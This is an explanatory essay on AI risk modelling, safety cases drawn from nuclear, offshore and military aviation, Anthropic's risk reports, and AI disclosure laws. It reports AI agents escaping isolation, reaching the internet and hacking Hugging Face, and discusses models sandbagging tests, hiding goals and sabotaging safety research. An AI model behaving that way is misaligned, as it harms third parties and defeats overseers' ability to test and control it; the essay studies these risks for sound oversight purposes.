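*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates that cybercrime would cost an extra $67.9 billion a year if the public had access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview. The paper starts from an estimate in *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) that cybercrime currently costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It divides this cost among ten kinds of attack and adds its own estimates of how AI would change each one. For skilled criminals, it draws on a test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts.

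That figure is far less precise than it looks. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves and did not simulate the uncertainty. They also left out any benefit to defenders, but about 73% of the estimated harm comes from phishing and other routine crime, where they think defensive AI is most mature. If defenders prevented three-quarters of that harm, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

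But Anterola and colleagues mainly want to know whether the harm from public access would exceed $1 billion a year. Their estimate is about $13.6 billion even with the baseline at the bottom of its range, so a more exact baseline wouldn't change the answer. If only vetted users had access, restrictions would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would bring to keep the harm below $1 billion. Nobody has measured whether they do, so the decision about vetted access depends on the inputs that Anterola and colleagues know least about.

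A risk model can also be useful without producing a probability. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* calculates that an attack causing $100 billion of damage would have to black out about 100 million people for roughly a week. No recorded cyberattack on a power grid has caused even a thousandth of that disruption. The paper also finds no single technical obstacle that AI could remove to make such an attack possible. A high score on one hacking test would therefore be weak evidence of this danger, whereas for worms the ability to write one rare kind of attack code could account for most of the increase in danger.

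### What happened when nuclear engineers tried this

Critics say that such estimates make guesses look more precise than they are. Nuclear engineers had the same argument in the 1970s. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, which the physicist Norman Rasmussen led for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, estimated the probability of severe accidents at two American reactors. Its analysts used event trees, which follow a fault forward to its possible outcomes, and fault trees, which trace a failure back to combinations of causes. They put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The summary for the public said that an accident among 100 reactors was about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite strike.

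The commission then asked a panel led by another physicist, Harold Lewis, to review the study. In 1978 the panel reported that the method was sound and an advance on earlier work. But it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and it believed the study had greatly understated the uncertainty. It also criticised the public summary as a poor description of the study. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the overall risk estimate as reliable.

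Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Until then, regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe. The Reactor Safety Study had found that smaller leaks and human error contributed more to the risk, and this part of its analysis held up well.

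The probability itself is harder to judge. By the end of 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years, so fewer than one meltdown would be expected at the study's rate. Accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima had by then destroyed five reactor cores. The study covered only two American plants, so this isn't a fair test of it, but it does show the risk of applying a precise number beyond the systems it came from.

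The nuclear case supports the critics about totals, but it also supports the usual reply that people who refuse to estimate a risk still act on an unstated estimate. The regulators who concentrated on large pipes had in effect judged small leaks less important, and nobody could check that judgement until somebody wrote the probabilities down. Releasing an AI model similarly implies a view that the expected harm is tolerable. In a related proposal, Carpenter (2026) argues in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government should have insurers price severe AI risks, as it already does with hypothetical terrorist attacks.

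However, AI analysts have a harder task than Rasmussen's team did. Nuclear engineers had failure records for many of the pumps and valves in their fault trees, whereas successful hackers rarely publish their methods and unsuccessful ones leave even less evidence. Attackers also adapt, so an estimate can become wrong because defenders acted on it. For example, a safeguard that halves the success rate of one kind of attack may push criminals towards another.

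## Safety cases: from oil platforms and aircraft to AI models

A developer with test results and risk estimates still has to explain why, together, they make a release acceptable. A safety case sets out that explanation as an argument, so that others can check it for faulty steps. Engineers in the nuclear, oil, rail and defence industries have written safety cases for decades. Britain made them compulsory for oil platforms after a disaster, but 14 people died in another disaster aboard an aircraft that already had a safety case.

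### The parts of a safety case

The UK government's *MASSC Issue 3*, a manual on safety cases for military aircraft, works through an example whose top claim is that an aircraft is acceptably safe for a given operation in a given environment. Before arguing for this claim, the writer of the safety case has to specify which aircraft it covers and with which modifications, which missions, where, and how much risk the person in charge will accept, because nobody could support a claim that the aircraft is safe for every operation in every environment.

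The author then splits the claim into smaller ones. One is that the crew are competent, which requires that they are qualified, fly often enough to stay in practice, and are regularly assessed. The argument explains why these smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one. At the bottom is the evidence, such as training records and logbooks. It must include proof that supervisors check the logbooks, because a logbook that nobody checks supports very little. Some claims also depend on assumptions. For example, the claim that flying orders deal with the hazards assumes that somebody has identified all the credible hazards, and the author has to justify this elsewhere in the case.

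A good safety case also records what safety engineers call defeaters, which are reasons to think that a claim is false, some evidence is unsound, or a conclusion doesn't follow. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) advise authors to look for defeaters as they write and to record how they resolved each one.

The manual warns against "apologetic" safety cases, in which people gather the documents they already have and build the best argument those documents allow. A developer would make this mistake if it started from its existing benchmark scores and asked what they could prove.

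### An argument that a model cannot help attackers

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights and claims that the model cannot seriously help criminals attack hospital networks. "Serious help" might mean raising a moderately skilled gang's chance of success by more than one percentage point. The claim might cover the next twelve months, and it must also cover altered versions of the model, since anyone can retrain published weights.

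| Step | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer has listed all the important ways a model could help | Interviews with security experts and records of past attacks |
| 2 | A model that could help in any of these ways would pass at least one of the tests | A comparison of the test tasks with real attacks |
| 3 | The model fails every test | Test logs |
| 4 | The testers got as much out of the model as criminals could within a year | Results with better tools, retraining and many attempts |

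Step 3 is the easiest to document, but steps 2 and 4 carry most of the weight, because they turn a failed test into a conclusion about criminals. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in step 1, 90% in step 2, 99% in step 3 and 80% in step 4. If these doubts are independent, the chance that all four steps hold is 68%. Repeating the tests until the reviewer is 99.9% sure of step 3 leaves the total at 68%. Harder attempts to draw out the model's abilities, which raise confidence in step 4 to 95%, bring the total to 80%. (These figures measure how well the argument supports the claim. The model might be harmless even if one of the steps is wrong.)

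Step 4 fails if an outside team gets the model through a test by giving it better tools, or if the model recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed. Step 2 fails if criminals benefit from help that the tests leave out, such as patient coaching for a beginner. Evidence that the model refuses harmful requests would not support the argument, because refusals don't show that the model is unable to help, and retraining can remove them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) blurs this distinction between refusal and inability. Its sample claim is that a system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used", but the example relies on training that makes the model refuse.

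A second set of tests adds little if it shares the first set's flaws. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists defeaters for a safety case adapted from one by Google DeepMind. One is that two of the inability claims rest on the same kind of proxy test, which stands in for the real danger. The paper concludes that many of the defeaters would be fatal to a case that relied on inability alone.

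### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. The platform had a system of written work permits that should have prevented the mistake, but the staff did not follow it properly.

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and recommended in 1990 that the operator of every offshore platform submit a safety case to the regulator. Regulations made this a duty in 1992, and an operator may not run a platform until the regulator has accepted its case. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note in *Safety Cases* that the nuclear industry had developed safety cases since the 1950s. But the offshore rules applied the idea to a varied and fast-changing industry.

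Peter Wilkinson, who worked for the British offshore regulator in the 1990s, defends this choice in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He argues that rule-writers could never have kept up with technology, and that even platforms that look alike usually differ in design and equipment. Cullen therefore made operators find the hazards on their own platforms, while keeping some fixed rules. The regulator then has to be able to challenge what the operator writes.

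### The Nimrod safety case

Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, shortly after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably reached a very hot pipe in a compartment that the crew could not get to and that had no fire suppression system. The danger came from design changes made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989, long before work on a safety case for the fleet began in 2001.

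The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230, and the government published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. In the executive summary, reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he called the actual safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and blamed three organisations.

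- BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. The hot pipe, hazard H73, was both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately did not disclose how much was missing.
- The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read BAE's reports carefully. It then assessed the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".
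- QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without having read any of BAE's reports.

The people who flew and repaired the aircraft could have helped prepare the safety case, but they were not involved, and very few knew it existed. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

He traced much of this carelessness to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But after 30 years without a particular kind of accident, a fleet's yearly chance of one could still be as high as 9.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The chance could also have been rising, since old aircraft deteriorate and the RAF was using its Nimrods heavily. Meanwhile, the ministry was trying to cut the cost of its support work by 20% in five years.

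The Nimrod example doesn't show that a different kind of paperwork would have worked better. Anyone who read BAE's reports properly could have seen that hazard H73 was unresolved, and a checklist can also fail if people sign it without reading it. But the safety case made things worse in one respect by giving the ministry a reason to believe that somebody had dealt with the hazards.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) described similar faults in military safety cases generally. Many were long, obscure documents written by consultants who might never have seen the aircraft, and they gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process but seldom whether the argument was sound. Cullen had heard similar criticisms of railway safety cases in his inquiry into the Ladbroke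 Grove train crash, several years before XV230 was lost. Even so, Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable". He wanted the armed forces to write shorter ones themselves, with help from operators and maintainers, and to rename them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety.

### Evidence on results

Nobody has shown convincingly that safety cases reduce accidents. The British offshore oil figures that Wilkinson cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime started, which is too late for a before-and-after comparison. Other reforms also followed Piper Alpha, including a change of regulator, so a fall in accidents would have several possible explanations.

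Major disasters are also too rare to settle the question. Suppose an industry averages one every ten years without safety cases, and safety cases halve that rate. The chance of twenty years without a disaster would be 37% with safety cases and 14% without them. Even if nothing else had changed, a clean record that long would be less than three times as likely with safety cases as without them.

Most of the research instead relies on people's opinions. A 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which Wilkinson quotes, found good support for the view that the offshore rules improved the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before writing a safety case. Opinions were mixed on whether this improved safety culture, and some companies doubted that it was worth the cost.

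NASA has sponsored several reviews of assurance cases, the broader family that includes safety cases. *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation*, by Rinehart and Knight, describes twelve examples from different fields. For *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"*, Rinehart, Rowanhill and Knight (2017) spent a year studying how effective assurance cases are, reviewing more than 50 sources and interviewing nearly a dozen practitioners. They identified seven claims about what assurance cases achieve, including that the cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone. Habli and colleagues object that the support for these claims comes only from interviews and a literature with very little systematic testing. They conclude that the evidence for the method's value is weak, and their conclusion carries weight because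 they work on safety cases themselves.

The best detailed study, *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023), drew on 143 interviews and examined 13 safety cases from British hospitals, covering procedures such as prescribing and handing patients over between teams. The cases listed a median of 22 hazards, some of them previously unnoticed. Staff welcomed the chance to look for dangers before anyone was hurt. But they struggled to show they had reduced risks as far as was reasonably practicable, the usual purpose of a safety case, because many problems were beyond the control of front-line staff. Some teams instead used the document to ask senior managers for help. The managers then had to choose between fixing a predicted danger and one that had already harmed patients.

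No regulator reviewed these cases, so the study can't show what a regulator would have added. It suggests that safety cases are more useful for finding hazards than for proving that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an AI developer would need them for both.

In 2006 William Greenwell and colleagues surveyed real safety arguments and listed their common fallacies, such as circular reasoning and the omission of important evidence. The list is useful to reviewers, but the survey can't show whether avoiding these fallacies would have made the systems safer.

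### The dispute over confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. She mainly objects that people who set out to argue for safety will notice the evidence that supports their argument and overlook the rest. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to avoid completely.

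In a mailing-list debate, Leveson (2014) favoured prescribed procedures over safety cases, arguing that a company following a required process cannot choose which information to give the regulator. She pointed to SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which has an excellent record and does not use safety cases. She added that Britain's good record on workplace safety began at least a century before safety cases. She also reported that some American companies wanted safety cases to escape strict procedures, and doubted that US regulators would have the staff to judge the arguments.

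Les Chambers, an engineer who had written a safety case for an Asian underground railway, replied that the bias exists under every kind of regulation. Companies can hold a required review and produce beautiful paperwork without finding anything wrong. Another participant in the debate reports in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* that companies submit the same arguments for the same equipment under both kinds of regime. In response to the submarine example, Wilkinson argues that detailed rules can fit the whole fleet because one organisation runs it and it has only a few classes of vessel. He also rejects Leveson's statement that offshore oil had much higher accident rates after adopting safety cases, because she gave no source and the North Sea figures don't support it.

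Leveson is still right that fixed procedures leave less room for the bias, though these replies show that they don't remove it. A company that must run ten specified tests and report them all has fewer chances to be selective than one that picks its own evidence. But nobody yet knows which tests to require for frontier AI, and a list could be obsolete within a year. A sensible compromise would be to prescribe some tests and let the developer make its own case for the rest, much as Cullen combined rules with safety cases offshore.

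Defenders mostly propose to control the bias by having someone argue the other side. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) accepts that the criticisms identify real problems and recommends also investigating why a system may be unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby's search for defeaters has the same aim. Wilkinson relies on a rigorous challenge from a well-paid, expert regulator. The regulator's challenge is probably the most important of these remedies, because a company can adopt the other two by itself but may not look very hard for reasons to stop its own product.

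### Proposals for AI

Two papers from 2024 did the most to bring safety cases into discussions of frontier AI. In March, Joshua Clymer and three colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer could argue that its AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside measures would stop it, that it would behave well even if it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe. In October, Marie Buhl and colleagues described a safety case in *Safety cases for frontier AI* as having objectives, arguments, evidence and a scope. They thought developers of the time could rely on the argument from inability, because existing safety frameworks already contained it implicitly. They also valued safety cases because developers could change their methods as the technology changed.

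The argument from inability no longer works for hacking by the strongest models. OpenAI itself says that GPT-6 Astra has reached the Critical level, so the company has to base its safety case on its safeguards. Inability may still be a reasonable argument for weaker models, or for dangers that need more skill than current models have.

The UK AI Security Institute has helped turn the proposals into examples. In November 2024 Arthur Goemans and colleagues, some of them from the institute, published a template for an inability case about hacking. It starts with ways a model could cause harm, then moves to proxy tests and their results, much like the hospital example above. The institute's researchers have since helped outline cases for harder claims, including that safeguards prevent misuse and that a particular kind of training makes a model honest. These outlines show what a developer would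 need to prove, but much of the proof doesn't exist yet.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) names three characteristic features of safety cases: a structured argument, an assessment of how much confidence the argument deserves, and maintenance throughout the system's life. A diagram of claims alone does not meet safety engineers' expectations.

### Anthropic's February 2026 risk report

Anthropic's risk reports come fairly close to this form. They grew out of a trial version by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which rated the risk from misaligned models as "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic now publishes one every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and the August 2026 edition is 186 pages long.

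Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) begins with sabotage, in which a model with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For instance, the model might alter the results of safety research. The analysis focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic's staff were using heavily for coding and generating data.

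The first claim is about what to expect before testing the model. As evidence, Anthropic discusses its experience with earlier models, the behaviour that training rewards, and researchers' difficulty in deliberately producing models with coherent or subtle misalignment. The second claim is that tests before release found no dangerous, coherent goals, and that any misalignment was limited to particular contexts.

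Both claims matter, but the conclusion also depends heavily on the model not being good enough at deception to invalidate the evidence, a premise Anthropic states in a separate report on Opus 4.6. Suppose the first claim justifies a 10% chance that a model has a hidden dangerous goal. If the tests would expose such a goal nine times out of ten, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. If the model could hide the goal nine times out of ten, the same result lowers it only to about 9%.

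Another part of the report covers the risk of catastrophe from models that automate research and development. METR (2026) reviewed an early version and then one that took account of planned changes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concludes that this part still does not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about use of the model, but METR thought it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. The report's conclusion may still be true, but METR could identify the weak evidence because Anthropic had written its argument down.

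The report falls short of a full safety case mainly because no regulator has to accept its argument before Anthropic uses or releases a model. In the offshore industry, the regulator must accept an operator's case before the operator can run a platform. Anthropic publishes its report and invites reviewers. METR could say that the support for the argument was inadequate, but it had no power to stop the company from going ahead.

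The verdict is also hard to use as a limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August. These words alone don't show how much the risk grew or how much more would be unacceptable. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* identifies two unresolved doubts, or defeaters, in the August report: deliberate underperformance by a model is inherently hard to detect, and Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5. A full safety case would have to show how much confidence remains despite such doubts.

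Keeping a safety case up to date is also a problem. The part of the February report that METR reviewed covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not apply to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. Safeguards can also fail without anyone updating the safety case. Anthropic disclosed in August that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026, including when the February report was published. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company for revealing alarming facts it could have kept to itself. Under the military aircraft manual, Anthropic would have had to provide evidence much earlier that somebody was regularly checking whether the classifiers were on.

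## What developers must disclose, and how far they comply

Until recently, nearly everything the public knew about frontier models came from documents that developers chose to publish. Several governments now require some of this information, but they mostly have developers send the details to a regulator and publish a summary. A law can therefore be demanding for developers while the public still learns fairly little.

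### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Who must disclose | What, to whom and when | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for systemic risk | Training-data summary to the public at release; technical documentation to the AI Office on request; serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
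| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | Safety framework and transparency report to the public by release; incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | Description of training data to the public by release | None of its own | In force since January 2026 |
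| New York RAISE Act | Much the same developers as SB 53 | Much the same documents; incidents to the state within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same developers as SB 53 | Much the same documents; incidents to the state within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Starts 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
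| China's Interim Measures | Providers of public AI services that could sway opinion | Safety assessment and filing with the internet regulator before launch | Suspension of the service | In force since August 2023 |
| US federal framework | Developers that take part | Access to the model for the government up to 30 days before release | None | Voluntary since June 2026 |

The European Commission's AI Office had to wait a year before it could enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models and restrict access to them, among other powers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Act's requirements for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, are not yet in force. The EU has postponed most of them to December 2027, according to Gao (2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai).

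SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Its heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York requires identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois adds a yearly outside audit. President Trump has tried by executive order to limit state regulation of AI. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, because the leading developers operate in all three states.

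For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine would be $600 million, while a violation in California would cost at most $1 million.

China's rules are the oldest in the table. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion must assess the chatbot's safety and file with the Cyberspace Administration before offering it to the public. Under the national standard for these assessments, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. The questions cover topics such as political content, discrimination and privacy. The regulator publishes the names of the services it has accepted, but the public doesn't see the test results.

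Under an executive order from June 2026, developers may give the US federal government early access to a model. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice. The Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The public has learned very little from early access, though it may well help officials.

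### Capabilities and tests

A transparency report under SB 53 contains routine facts such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside testers. A developer can put all of this in a system card (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025), so companies that already published thorough cards had little to change.

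The law defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also involve particular dangers, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. A chatbot that encourages suicidal users in separate conversations could therefore do a great deal of harm without counting as a catastrophic risk.

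SB 53 also leaves the choice of tests to the developer, which must publish a framework explaining its approach and follow it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, explains the reasoning behind this. Governments may lock in bad rules if they regulate AI too early, or leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. A disclosure law gives them evidence in the meantime. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, takes a similar view in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that detailed rules cannot keep pace with the technology.

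The EU collects more information but makes less of it public. The AI Office can demand technical documentation of a model's design, training and testing. A Code of Practice gives developers a recognised way to comply, but they can choose another. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only its safety chapter. Developers that follow the safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. The report is fairly close to a safety case, as it includes test results and the developer's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. Developers need to publish only a summary, and only as far as publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

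The most capable models may never appear in a public report, because developers use some of them internally for months or don't release them at all. These models sometimes run with fewer safeguards than public ones, as Narayan notes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026). California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). The summaries are confidential, so the public can't judge how informative they are.

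Developers' record before these laws explains why legislators didn't rely on promises. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 came so late that British lawmakers asked about the company's earlier commitments, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). A large developer that failed to publish such a document today for a model covered by SB 53 would be breaking the law.

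*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, checked a wider set of promises. It scored the public disclosures of 16 companies using a detailed guide based on eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and the average was about 50%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on securing model weights. As with the scorecards, a company with excellent security would have scored zero if it had disclosed nothing about it.

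### Training data and computing power

The public has a right to more information about training data than about most other subjects, largely because of copyright. Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content, which should help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The form for this summary covers the model, its data sources and how the developer processed the data. Developers must also list the websites they took the most material from.

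Developers can answer some questions very vaguely. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticizes the form for accepting broad ranges instead of exact quantities. One range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so a developer that trained a model on 2 billion tokens would tick the same box as one that used 9 trillion, or 4,500 times as much data. Maynard, a blogger who compared the summaries, found that every developer reported using publicly available datasets, so that answer barely distinguishes them.

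California's AB 2013 has similar requirements. The California Legislature's *SB 53* summarises it as requiring developers to post documentation about the training data for generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. Developers must do this each time they release a new system or substantially change an old one. The documentation must state, for example, whether the data include copyrighted or personal material, but it can again give the number of data points as a general range.

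Compliance with the EU rule started low but has improved. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summary that followed the EU's form. By August 2026 the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, had found 39 summaries. It estimated in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that another 20 models should have had one, which would mean about a third of the required summaries were missing.

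Maynard says many of the gaps may be lawful, because models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 don't need a summary until August 2027. That can't explain the 20 missing summaries the lab counted, because the lab excluded those older models. But the lab had to judge for itself which models the rule covers, and it calls its analysis preliminary.

Developers mostly disclose computing power to regulators rather than the public. The EU's technical documentation must give the number of operations used in training, the training time and the energy consumed, but developers don't have to publish any of this, and neither Californian law requires them to. Stanford HAI found that 10 of the 13 companies in the 2025 Transparency Index disclosed none of the key information about their environmental impact, such as energy and water use. Publishing the total computing power would reveal little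 about how to build a model and would help outsiders tell which models fall under which law, so the case for keeping it secret seems fairly weak.

### Incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of a group of AI agents with some of the usual safeguards turned off. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but Narayan reports that they found a way to communicate, reached the internet together and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

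OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the EU's AI Office and disclosed it publicly. California officials said it fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law's definitions, an incident generally has to involve death, injury, or harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody died in the hack, and it caused far less than $1 billion of damage.

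A near miss can be almost as informative as a disaster, and for catastrophic risks it may be the only warning anyone gets. Suppose one loss of control in 1,000 does catastrophic harm. If the law required reports only of the catastrophe, regulators would on average miss 999 chances to learn from a smaller failure first. If the threshold were much lower, developers could overwhelm a small state office with reports of trivial errors. The Hugging Face hack was clearly not trivial, though, and a month later even OpenAI asked California to expand the safeguards in SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

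The EU's threshold is lower but less clear. The AI Act covers incidents that cause serious harm to people's health, to property or to the environment, seriously disrupt critical infrastructure, or breach laws that protect fundamental rights. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the Hugging Face hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Code of Practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm, but these have little effect if the developer decides that the incident doesn't count.

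OpenAI seems to have read the duty narrowly. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* describes three incidents involving its agents.

- OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack.
- It did not report an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.
- It filed no formal report about RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers said in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted attack.

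If OpenAI is right about RubyGems, it may have had nothing serious to report. But under the present rules, the company whose agents may have caused an incident is also the first to judge how serious it was. Regulators could question OpenAI's judgement only because outsiders had found traces of the agents' activity.

Nobody outside government yet knows how many reports California has received. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, the Office of Emergency Services must begin issuing yearly anonymised reports by 1 January 2027, so the first official summary should appear soon. It won't include the hack that prompted much of the debate, so a low number would be hard to interpret.

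### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office asked how they protect models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor models in use. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that had not published a training-data summary, Euractiv reports in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

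These requests are the first step in a fairly slow procedure. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine for its silence only after that. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or demand particular safety measures. In September its spokesman said it could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers this remark new in connection with specific incidents.

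Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office approached the two companies after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. In November the Commission followed up by asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission wanted to know about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. The Commission was still gathering information at that point.

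Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act mainly regulates models on the EU market, while most of the agents that hacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI had never released. If the Act is read narrowly, the duty to report would be weakest for internal models, which can be the most capable and the least restricted.

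The AI Office also has to take much of what developers tell it on trust. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaigners, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers ask the EU to build the capacity to check developers' statements, such as those about computing power and test results. Like a scorecard, a regulator that can demand documents but can't check them relies on developers to tell the truth, although a developer that lies to the regulator risks a penalty.

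A November report for the governor recommends that California go well beyond disclosure by setting baseline safety standards, extending incident reporting and gaining the power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These changes would need new legislation, but the recommendations suggest that officials found the first year of reports insufficient.

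### OpenAI's loss record and Anthropic's share filing

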